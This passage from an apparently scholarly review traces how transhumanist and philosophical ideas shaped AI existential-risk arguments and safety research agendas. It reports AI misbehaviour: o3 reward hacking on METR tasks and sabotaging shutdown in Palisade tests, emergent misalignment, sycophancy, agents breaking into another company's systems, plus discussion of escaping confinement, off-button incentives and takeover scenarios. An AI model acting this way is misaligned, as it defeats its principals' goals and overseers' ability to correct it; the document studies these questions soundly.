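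Transhumanists disagreed about what future they wanted. In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) finds three visions of the future in mostly American writings since the 1960s and connects each with a strand of liberalism. The first emphasizes individuals' unlimited freedom to remake themselves. The second relies on the market to produce order, as many Extropians did. The third adds up everyone's interests over the long term, which is close to what Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*. In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier treats the prevention of existential risk as another transhumanist vision, alongside revolutionary change and gradual, ethical enhancement. If that is right, Bostrom did not abandon transhumanism when he turned to risk.

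Gleiberman (2023) makes a much stronger claim in *Effective Altruism*, a working paper from the University of Antwerp, calling effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that transhumanists first promoted their favourite technologies as ways of saving lives, then found it more effective to present the same aims as a matter of safety. In her account, admitting that AI might kill everyone protected them from charges of naive optimism, and they could still insist that somebody had to build it.

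Gleiberman's best evidence is a strategy document from 2002 by James Hughes, who worked with Bostrom in the World Transhumanist Association. Hughes advised transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept that governments should ensure that new technologies were safe, effective and fairly distributed. Gleiberman adds that Bostrom, Hughes and others created new organizations, including the Future of Humanity Institute, to make transhumanism a serious topic for academics and policymakers.

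Hughes's document shows that at least one leading transhumanist thought talking about safety was good politics. But "safe and effective" is what regulators require of a new medicine, and it has little to do with machines that exterminate us. Bostrom was already worrying about such machines in 1996, on a mailing list where he had no sceptical public to reassure. The concern came before the strategy, so it cannot have been invented to serve it, though the strategy may have made people keener to talk about it.

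The Trojan horse comparison also fits some of the people involved better than others. Gleiberman quotes Bostrom saying in 2015 that "it would be a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed", so she is right that he wanted the technology he warned about. Yudkowsky now wants AI research to stop, which is hard to reconcile with a covert plan to promote it. Gleiberman also regards effective altruism's work on poverty as a stepping stone to transhumanist aims. Ord did write about human enhancement with Bostrom three years before he co-founded Giving What We Can, which shows that he knew transhumanist ideas well, but not that his concern about malaria was a cover for them.

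### One family of ideologies?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the ethics of AI, and Émile P. Torres have argued that these movements form a single bundle. They call it TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL* by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. Singularitarians want to bring about the singularity, cosmists want to spread intelligence through space, and rationalists here are the community around Yudkowsky's LessWrong. In a later reference article, also titled *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s and traces its roots to twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian cosmism.

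Gebru and Torres want to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence at all, and their answer covers both the people who expect paradise from it and those who expect doom. Torres says in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the two sides have common origins in the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies. This is true of many individuals. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were active Extropians who became important to rationalists and effective altruists, and both thought superintelligence could be wonderful or fatal.

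The connection with eugenics is harder to judge. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. But early eugenicists wanted the state to decide who had children, while most transhumanists want individuals to decide for themselves. Gebru and Torres therefore distinguish two waves of eugenics, as *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) explains in summarizing their paper. The second wave relies on new genetic technology and individual choice rather than control of breeding. This distinction makes the connection easier to defend but also weaker, since many people who accept embryo selection reject nearly everything that made the first wave notorious. The connection also does little to explain where the fear of machines came from,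 because Butler, Wiener and Good didn't belong to any of these movements.

Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied to Gebru and Torres in the essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They accused the critics of thinking like conspiracy theorists and of ignoring the progressive wing of each movement. They criticized the acronym again in *Are we living in fast times* (2025), an episode of the political podcast Bungacast. Hughes is defending his own movement, but the strategy document that Gleiberman uses against him supports him here, because it shows transhumanists arguing for equality and regulation in 2002.

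In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan is more sympathetic to the label. Someone explaining American politics to a medieval peasant would start with what Republicans and Democrats have in common, such as a belief in elections. Similarly, people in Silicon Valley who disagree bitterly about AI share assumptions that outsiders might find strange, such as that human minds aren't special and that our descendants should spread across the stars. But Brennan complains that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all, when an effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

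Gebru and Torres seem to accept part of this. According to Globaia's simplified guide to their paper, they say that not everyone associated with the bundle believes all of it and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to it. The concession is reasonable, but it weakens their explanation. If an engineer at an AI company has never heard of the ideologies, the ideologies can explain her work only through the company's founders or funders, who were also motivated by money and rivalry.

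These histories are also less independent than they look. Torres co-wrote two of them, and Gleiberman thanks Taillandier for comments. Torres was also once "a sort of transhumanist", according to Sirius's interview *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town*. A former believer may understand the movement better than other critics, but may also be more inclined to treat it as a single creed.

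### What the philosophers added

In several cases, critics could do more with the academic versions of old ideas than with the originals, which suggests that the philosophers did more than make those ideas respectable. Nobody can test Clemmensen's claim that many goals would lead a machine to destroy humanity as a side effect, because he never said which goals he meant. Bostrom's list of five instrumental values was specific enough for Gallow to test, and only part of it held up.

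The argument about self-improvement changed in a similar way. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about an assumption in 1996, and Chalmers later made it an explicit premise, the proportionality thesis. Thorstad could then criticize that premise directly.

New definitions can change conclusions too. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, for example, put permanent dictatorship in the same category as extinction. His term "singleton" contributed less, since people had discussed world government for centuries, but it is useful because it also covers rule by a machine.

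Bostrom and Chalmers did more than make existing ideas respectable. They took claims that list members had made in passing and stated them precisely enough for others to find the mistakes. Philosophers weren't the only people who could do such work. Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Yudkowsky had both written in detail about machines' goals before Bostrom's 2012 paper.

### Without Oxford

By 2012 DeepMind's founders, Russell, and Tallinn, who co-founded the Cambridge centre, had all come to the subject without going through Oxford. They would probably have done so even if James Martin had given his money to another university and Bostrom had never had an institute. The public had also heard warnings. Beard and Torres mention the computer scientist Bill Joy, who argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people should give up some dangerous lines of research, and Martin Rees, who in 2003 put civilization's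 chance of surviving the century at about 50 per cent.

DeepMind, the Cambridge centre and some concern about superintelligence would therefore probably exist without Bostrom's institute, but that concern might have taken a different form. Joy and Rees warned about dangerous technologies much as physicists had warned about nuclear weapons, and Russell approached AI as an engineering problem. Without Bostrom and Ord, fewer people might have thought of AI as one of several threats to humanity's whole future, or compared it with pandemics and asteroids when deciding where to give money.

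AI researchers left to themselves might also have reached a more reassuring conclusion. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) cites a study of long-term AI futures that the field's main professional association ran in 2008 and 2009. The participants were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion. They had the expertise and standing to start a debate about superintelligence, but did not think one was urgent. Rapid progress in AI after 2012 might have changed their minds anyway, as it later changed Hinton's.

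Academic standing does seem to have changed who listened, but the evidence is mixed. The strongest example is Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had criticized Yudkowsky's institute but changed his mind partly because of the debate over Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. However, the book was also more systematic than Yudkowsky's essays, and AI had improved in the meantime. To isolate the effect of Bostrom's Oxford affiliation, one would want to compare how people received the same argument with and without it.

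Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008, is the closest thing to a test of whether a prestigious publisher was enough to attract influential readers. If it was, they should have discovered him through that book. Tallinn, the best-documented convert of those years, discovered him online instead. He is only one reader, but programmers who read blogs probably didn't need a university's endorsement to take an idea seriously.

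Academics probably did need philosophers to make the ideas respectable. A journal organized a symposium on Chalmers's paper, but it is hard to imagine one doing the same for *Staring Into the Singularity*, which Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager. Chalmers's paper was better as well as more respectable, but some of the contributors would never have opened an essay by an unknown author without a degree. The claim that philosophers made the ideas respectable is therefore most convincing when applied to professors, plausible for some funders, and weakest for DeepMind's founders.

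### Origins and merits

This history doesn't settle whether the arguments are good. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, mixes the arguments' origins with their merits when he blames the weaknesses of Bostrom's and others' speculations largely on their "techno-utopian slant". He also objects to the reasoning itself, arguing that software built to pursue a fixed goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom can answer that the machine would seek control as a means to whatever goal it had. Whether that answer succeeds doesn't depend on any techno-utopian slant.

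The essay *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* claims that Gebru and Torres's complaints about secular prophecy echo Christian debates of the early and mid twentieth century about whether people could build God's kingdom on Earth. Even if that is correct, it doesn't refute their complaints, just as transhumanist origins don't refute Bostrom's arguments.

The origin of an argument matters more when we rely on other people's judgement of it. Suppose that half of all arguments about AI are sound, and that transhumanists, who find the subject exciting, accept 90 per cent of the sound ones and 60 per cent of the unsound ones. Learning that they accept an argument raises the chance that it is sound only from 50 to 60 per cent. If sceptical outsiders accept 60 per cent of the sound ones and 10 per cent of the unsound ones, their acceptance raises the chance to 86 per cent. Someone who can't assess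 the arguments should therefore give less weight to the agreement of a hundred Extropians than their number suggests. Someone who can assess the arguments should do that instead. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) does so by challenging leading arguments for existential risk from AI, and points out that if they fail, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively better causes to support.

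A movement's values can also explain why its members didn't question certain premises. Beard and Torres argue that the first wave's commitment to transhumanism and utilitarianism narrowed what its researchers studied, though it didn't necessarily make their claims false. For example, Bostrom in 2002 counted a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential disaster. Most transhumanists would agree, so they had little reason to ask whether people might be better off never building superintelligence. Gleiberman is right that treating superintelligence as inevitable makes that question easy to skip. But transhumanists did question some premises. Hanson, one of the list's regulars, raised the best early objection to the idea of rapid self-improvement.

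We can test how much an argument owes to transhumanism by removing its transhumanist premises. Bostrom's claim that stagnation would be a catastrophe fails without them, because it depends on the value of becoming posthuman. His main argument in *Superintelligence* would be almost unchanged, since it is about what machines could do and what goals they would have. It needs a value judgement only at the end, that it would be a catastrophe if a machine killed everyone, and people who have no wish to live forever or leave the Earth can agree with that.

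## Technical questions the framing favoured and those it left aside

Bostrom's main argument is about one very capable agent with a fixed goal, and this picture suggested what safety researchers should work on. The agent's makers have to give it a good goal, because it will pursue whatever goal it has. It will also resist changes to that goal, so they must find a way to keep it correctable or else confine it. They also need a theory of good reasoning, since the agent may redesign itself until none of their code is left. The speed of the takeoff determines how long they have to solve these problems and whether they can learn from mistakes.

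### The 2014 agenda

Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a research programme on this picture. MIRI announced the programme in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), five months after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) cited Bostrom and Omohundro on the danger and described six research topics.

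One topic was how a machine could learn what people value. A superintelligence with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources, kidnap test subjects and cover the land with robotic laboratories. Its makers would want it to cure cancer without doing anything bad, but nobody can write "anything bad" in code. Soares and Fallenstein suggested teaching the machine by example, as engineers teach programs to recognize cats. But a machine shown many happy people labelled "good" might conclude that it should build simple mechanical figures that look happy. They therefore wanted a machine that could notice which questions its examples left open and ask people about them.

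Another topic was how to keep an agent correctable. If an agent expects to achieve 100 units of its goal by running and none if someone presses its off button, it has a reason to disable the button. But if its designers give it 200 units for being switched off, it has a reason to press the button itself. Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute, suggested making the agent indifferent, which here would mean giving it the same 100 units for being switched off. Soares and Fallenstein thought this was only a partial solution. One difficulty is that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working.

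Soares and Fallenstein had less confidence in confining a superintelligence. In 2002 two researchers had reported that an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator had instead turned part of a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A superintelligence might find much stranger ways to escape confinement, so Soares and Fallenstein preferred agents with no reason to escape.

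The other four topics were about what an ideal agent would be. In decision theory, for example, Soares and Fallenstein considered an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If the agent treats its copy's choice as fixed, defecting always gains it 1. But the two will do the same thing, so the agent is choosing between 2 and 1, and it should cooperate. They wanted a theory that gives this answer and could also be used to work out what to do when the other player is only similar.

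MIRI's research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* covered how an agent could trust a more intelligent successor. If the agent could check everything the successor would do, the successor wouldn't be more intelligent. The agent might instead try to prove that the successor reasons soundly, but results related to Gödel's theorem make it hard for a formal system to prove this about another system that reasons the same way. The agenda also covered how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and how it should handle uncertainty about the results of calculations it has no time to finish. MIRI later renamed the agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which describes most of it better.

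Soares and Fallenstein compared their work to the early theory of computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches every possible sequence of moves. No computer can do this, but engineers could see from the ideal what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the machines existed, and thought that safety and capability would have to develop together.

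The reader was right about how the field would develop, since engineers built today's language models without any such theory. But Soares and Fallenstein had expected that people might build powerful systems that worked for reasons nobody understood, and they regarded this as the danger. It is a serious danger if the takeoff is fast. If the takeoff is slow, engineers can learn from the failures of weaker systems and have less need for the theory beforehand.

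### Concrete Problems

Amodei, Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley described five problems that researchers could study with existing machine learning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They wrote about accidents, in which a system causes harm that its designers did not intend, and their main example was an office cleaning robot. They thought that discussing superintelligence was unnecessary and could make the discussion too speculative. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, likewise called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

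The table compares the two sets of problems.

| 2014 agenda | *Concrete Problems* (2016) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what people value | Reward hacking; scalable oversight | Carried over |
| Having a low impact on the world | Negative side effects | Carried over |
| Keeping an agent correctable | A brief mention under side effects | Mostly dropped |
| Confinement | A sandbox that separates the agent from its reward signal | Reduced to one precaution |
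| Reasoning about a world that contains the agent | Agents that tamper with their own rewards | Partly carried over |
| Decision theory; unfinished calculations; trusting a smarter successor | No section | Dropped |
| No section | Safe exploration; robustness to new conditions | New |

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A robot that earns rewards for cleaning up messes might make messes to clean up. Amodei and colleagues used the same example of the accidental radio as Soares and Fallenstein, but they also used ordinary cases, such as an advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular still.

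Side effects are harmful changes that the goal doesn't mention, as when a robot knocks over a vase because the vase is in its way. One remedy is to penalize the robot for changing anything, but then it might stop people from changing things too. Another is to penalize only the differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. This works badly if the robot is already carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing might mean dropping it.

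Scalable oversight was the problem that led most directly to a widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People can't inspect everything a cleaning robot does, so it has to learn from a few careful judgements and many easily obtained signals, such as whether the floor looks clean. Paul Christiano, Amodei, Jan Leike and others helped to create the method in 2017.

The two new problems came from everyday machine learning. A robot that is still learning might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, and one that learned its job in an office might be dangerous in a factory. In an interview published by Conn (2016), Amodei said that his interest in safety began with failures like these, such as speech recognizers that worked well for Americans but badly for people with other accents. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted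 to study systems like the ones people were already building.

Amodei's account suggests that he would have become interested in safety without the philosophers, but the paper still had close ties to them. Christiano, who co-wrote it, had written a technical report for MIRI in 2014, and the acknowledgements thank Toby Ord, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey for discussions. The influence was mutual, as MIRI soon adapted its own agenda to machine learning. Taylor (2016) described eight research areas for advanced machine-learning systems, some about giving a system the right goal and others about limiting the harm if the goal is wrong.

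### Goals that nobody wrote

Language models don't fit neatly into the picture of an agent with a fixed goal. Developers train a model to predict text and then adjust it using people's ratings and other feedback. They choose what to reward, but no line of the finished program specifies a goal. Even a perfect reward might therefore produce the wrong behaviour. For example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned a different behaviour that earned the same reward in training.

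Soares and Fallenstein had discussed a similar mistake in their example of the mechanical happy figures. But in most of their agenda, they assumed an agent with definite preferences and asked how it should act on them. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) likewise found that formal work on AI safety often starts from an objective and a perfectly rational agent. These assumptions make the mathematics easier, but they leave out how people and institutions use a system.

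The picture also gave researchers little reason to measure existing models. Bostrom's treacherous turn implies that passing a test proves little, and Soares and Fallenstein thought that even extensive testing would not be enough to justify trusting a superintelligence. By contrast, Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments that could start immediately, such as putting a simulated agent in a room full of vases and checking whether it learned to avoid them without being told. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) credits Dan Hendrycks and colleagues with widening "safety" in 2022 to include monitoring AI systems and studying their effects on society.

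Neither the 2014 agenda nor *Concrete Problems* dealt with misuse at any length. Soares and Fallenstein warned that a superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, but they left the issue aside. Amodei and colleagues listed the abuse of AI as a related subject. Yet an AI that does exactly what its user wants is more dangerous if the user wants to make a biological weapon. Nielsen argued in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, whether or not it escapes control. He thought some alignment work increases this danger by speeding up progress towards dangerous capabilities.

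### Services and committees

Two alternatives to the single agent came from people close to the philosophers. Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) at Bostrom's institute. He pointed out that people usually want AI for particular tasks, such as translating a document or designing an engine, and that a system can do such a task with limited time and resources and then stop. He argued that a large enough collection of these task-specific services could do everything a superintelligent agent could, including develop new services, so AI research could speed up enormously without any one machine rewriting itself. Drexler didn't claim that this world would be safe, since people could misuse the services or combine them into dangerous agents.

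Drexler's critics replied that people would build agents anyway, because agents would be more useful than services. Both sides were partly right. Most people use language models much as Drexler expected, asking for something and receiving an answer. But one general model now does thousands of tasks that he might have given to separate services. Companies have also turned such models into agents, because customers want them to finish long jobs without supervision.

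Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI, and the computer scientist David Krueger asked what happens when many people rely on many AI systems. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), known as ARCHES, they distinguished four cases, according to whether one or several people rely on one or several systems. Most alignment research concerned one person and one system. Critch and Krueger thought that companies would have good commercial reasons to solve much of that problem, because customers want products that obey them, but that nobody had as strong a reason to ensure that many obedient systems produce a good result together.

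Suppose ten fishing companies each have an AI that does exactly what its owner wants. Each AI helps its company catch more fish, and soon there are none left. All ten systems are aligned with their owners, yet every owner is worse off. Making the systems more obedient would not help, but giving them a way to negotiate and keep agreements might.

Critch and Krueger also did not treat superintelligence as a requirement. They were concerned with "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop once they had released it. Such AI might not be a single agent or have human-level general intelligence. They examined how each of 29 research areas might reduce or increase the risk. Their report covers a wider range of work than MIRI's agenda, but it is less clear which work matters most.

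### The argument rebuilt

Others kept Bostrom's concern about misaligned machines but changed the reasons for it. Adamczewski (2019), then at Bostrom's institute, traced this change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. He found that the argument in *Superintelligence* relied on a sudden jump in AI's abilities to explain both how one system could get far ahead of the rest and how a treacherous turn could take people by surprise.

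Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capability but still thought humans could lose control of the future to misaligned AI. In their version, people gradually hand over more of the world's work to machines. The risk doesn't depend on one machine being far ahead of the others, because the machines are collectively far more capable than humans. Adamczewski also described arguments about misuse, war between great powers, and competition that erodes human values, none of which requires misalignment. He noted that these newer arguments were much less detailed than Bostrom's.

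An obvious question about the gradual version is why people would not fix the machines while they were still weak. A reader replied in the comments that a misaligned system might be useful enough that people would keep it even if they saw the problem and didn't know how to solve it. This is plausible, since companies often sell products with known faults. But it shows only that correction might fail, and the argument would need evidence about how quickly faults grow and how people respond to them.

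Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind, reworked the argument for existential risk to apply to trained systems in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He called it the "second species" argument, because humans might lose control to smarter machines much as gorillas have lost control to us. The argument is that people will build AI much more intelligent than humans, that it will pursue large-scale goals of its own, that those goals will conflict with ours, and that it will therefore gain control of the future. Bostrom had usually started with a goal and asked how a machine would pursue it, whereas Ngo asked why training would produce a machine with large-scale goals at all. He treated agency as a matter of degree that depends on abilities such as planning ahead and pursuing a goal consistently, and thought some forms of training would encourage these abilities more than others.

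Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) attached probabilities to a similar argument. He considered AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how having power would help them. His six claims were about the years up to 2070, and each probability after the first assumes that the earlier claims are true:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent).
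2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65 per cent).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. This will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

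Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The probabilities were his own judgements, so the product is no more reliable than they are. But his version lets critics say exactly where they disagree. Someone who expects people to notice and contain misbehaving systems could lower the fifth figure to 4 per cent, which would reduce the total to about half a per cent. Carlsmith's argument depends on instrumental convergence, but not on a sudden takeoff or a machine with one fixed goal.

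Philosophers have since made this version a standard target. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat the "Problem of Power-Seeking" as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an agent can want power without wanting it enough to exterminate anyone. Most states seek power but don't try to destroy every other state, perhaps partly because they care a little about the people who live there. Trained systems may also care a little about people, since they learn from human writing. This makes the objection stronger against the rebuilt argument than against the argument about a machine that wants only paperclips.

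### What safety researchers publish

Much research on safe AI has little to do with any of these arguments. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*. This gave them 2,783 papers, and they kept the 383 that were mainly about AI, gave safety as a reason for the work and offered something of general use.

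Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted AI safety papers into eight groups by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as mislabelled images. The second dealt with a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers, and the third with systems that don't meet their users' requirements. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", contained the work closest to MIRI's, on agents that rewrite themselves or resist correction, and the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, like that in aviation.

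The order of the groups depends partly on the search. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so searching for it brings in many papers about noisy data. The review also left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most unpublished papers, where followers of Bostrom and Yudkowsky often present their work, and the search ended in November 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged these omissions. Their review is good evidence that much safety research would exist without the philosophers, but it can't show what share of all safety research that is.

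### Models in 2025 and 2026

Recent models have behaved in some of the ways that Bostrom and MIRI described. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one case it was supposed to write a faster program but instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. METR asked the model ten times whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, and it answered no each time. This resembles Bostrom's machine that knows what its programmers meant and pursues its goal anyway. *Concrete Problems* also predicted this kind of behaviour, without assuming superintelligence.

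The evidence about correctability is less clear. Palisade Research, another group that tests AI, gave o3 some maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow it. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts such resistance. But two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, found that the resistance disappeared when they made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task. The model may have been trying to follow conflicting instructions rather than protect itself.

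Other findings fit the earlier framing poorly. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. Nobody had given it that goal, and writing insecure code does not require it. The training seems to have changed the model's general character, a change that is hard to describe as a mistake in specifying a goal or as a sensible means of achieving one.

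In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, even when they described bad ideas. OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback from users. This was the kind of failure that *Concrete Problems* had described, because approval is easy to measure but doesn't always match what is good for people. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and the model did nothing to stop it. That is reassuring about this model, but it is little evidence of how a model that could understand and prevent its own replacement would behave.

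In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents pursued a task beyond their authorised limits and broke into another company's systems. This fits the older arguments, although those arguments did not focus on coordination among so many agents.

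## Social and ethical questions the framing favoured and those it left aside

Safety researchers took many of their technical problems from the picture of a single powerful agent, but the social and ethical questions came more from Bostrom's definition of existential risk. If the worst possible outcome is a permanent loss of humanity's potential, the most important fact about a harm is whether people could ever recover from it.

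The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm while it wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. The accusations ruined many of them, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. But the country could compensate the families and change the system, so by Bostrom's definition the scandal was far from an existential catastrophe.

### What the definition brought into view

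The definition drew attention to disasters that are very unlikely but would be permanent, and so to the question of how far anyone can trust a tiny probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is the true risk only if the calculation is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

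Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would destroy the Earth. Suppose that physicists put the risk at one in a billion, that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in 10,000 if the physicists' argument were flawed. The total risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the physicists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same reasoning should make longtermists suspicious of a claim that a donation cuts the risk of extinction by one in 10 billion.

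The definition also gave philosophers a reason to think early about digital minds. Nearly all the future lives in Bostrom's larger estimate in *Astronomical Waste* were simulated, so it mattered greatly whether simulated people would be conscious. In their 2014 chapter on the ethics of AI, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon. *Superintelligence* added a danger Bostrom called "mind crime". To predict human behaviour, a machine might run simulations detailed enough to be conscious and delete them afterwards.

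Digital minds would also cause political problems. If a mind can copy itself a million times before an election, giving every copy a vote lets it choose the government, but denying the copies a vote treats them as inferior. Few people outside this circle took such questions seriously in 2014, but ten years later Anthropic hired a researcher to work on the welfare of its models. However, the principle of equal status doesn't resolve the difficult question of which systems are conscious.

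### People harmed now

The most common complaint about the framing, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", is that it diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI already harms, many of them poor or from minorities. During Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, the US vice president, Kamala Harris, asked of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, "is that not existential for her?" Harris was deliberately using the word in a different sense from Bostrom's. Victor Wang, writing in Tech Policy Press, takes her to be asking whose safety counts, a question that is easy to skip when people talk about "humanity".

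Wang shows that the answer affects policy. The White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights treated discrimination as a safety problem, whereas a 2024 California bill concentrated on mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could pass either test and fail the other. (The governor vetoed the bill.)

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction argument in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about grants and careers, because people can worry about both problems at once, while a grant or a career spent on one is not available for the other.

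In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think the field is defined too narrowly. Their preferred definition, the Safety Conception, includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They compare it with two narrower definitions that they find in practice. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophes from future systems, and would exclude many ordinary experiments on existing models. The Engineering Conception limits it to the methods of safety engineering, and would exclude Bostrom's arguments about machines' goals.

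Harding and Kirk-Giannini's best argument is that large and small harms often have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because both were in the text it learned from. They therefore want ethics and safety researchers to share conferences, and they want companies to stop keeping separate teams for the two.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that under the Safety Conception, work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority but could still earn priority on its merits. They suspect that it wouldn't, but they don't make the comparison, and donors who accept the Safety Conception could still disagree about where money should go, depending on whose lives they count. Suppose that $1 million could either protect 10,000 people from discrimination or cut the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. The second option would save 80 people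 now alive on average, so many donors would choose the first. If they also counted future lives, using Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of 10¹⁴, the second option would save a million on average.

### Slow routes to catastrophe

Bostrom's best-known scenarios are sudden, and in *The Precipice* Ord defined a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that this focus on "decisive" risks leaves out "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an otherwise survivable shock destroys it.

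Her example is set in 2040 and involves no superintelligence. Deepfakes have made people distrust the news, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organize a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

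Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, so a collapse could spread everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a worse collapse. But an existential catastrophe must also be permanent, and she says less about why survivors could not rebuild.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a slower route that needs no final shock. They argued that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people's work. We have never seen what they would do without that need. The following version of their scenario shows how it might disappear:

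1. AI systems do office work more cheaply than people. Firms that keep their staff lose business to firms that don't, so even reluctant managers replace them.
2. Wages, which have long made up about 60 per cent of US national income, fall towards nothing. Students stop training for jobs that they expect machines to take, which speeds up the change.
3. The government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but the state no longer depends on its citizens' taxes, and they now depend on its payments.
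4. AI companies spend some of their new wealth on lobbying and advertising. People get more of their news, entertainment and companionship from AI systems, and find it harder to organize against the change.
5. The state automates its offices, police and army. Strikes no longer stop anything, and no soldier is left who might refuse to fire on a crowd.
6. Businesses run by machines outbid people for land and energy. The government could protect people's share, but they no longer have any way to make it do so.

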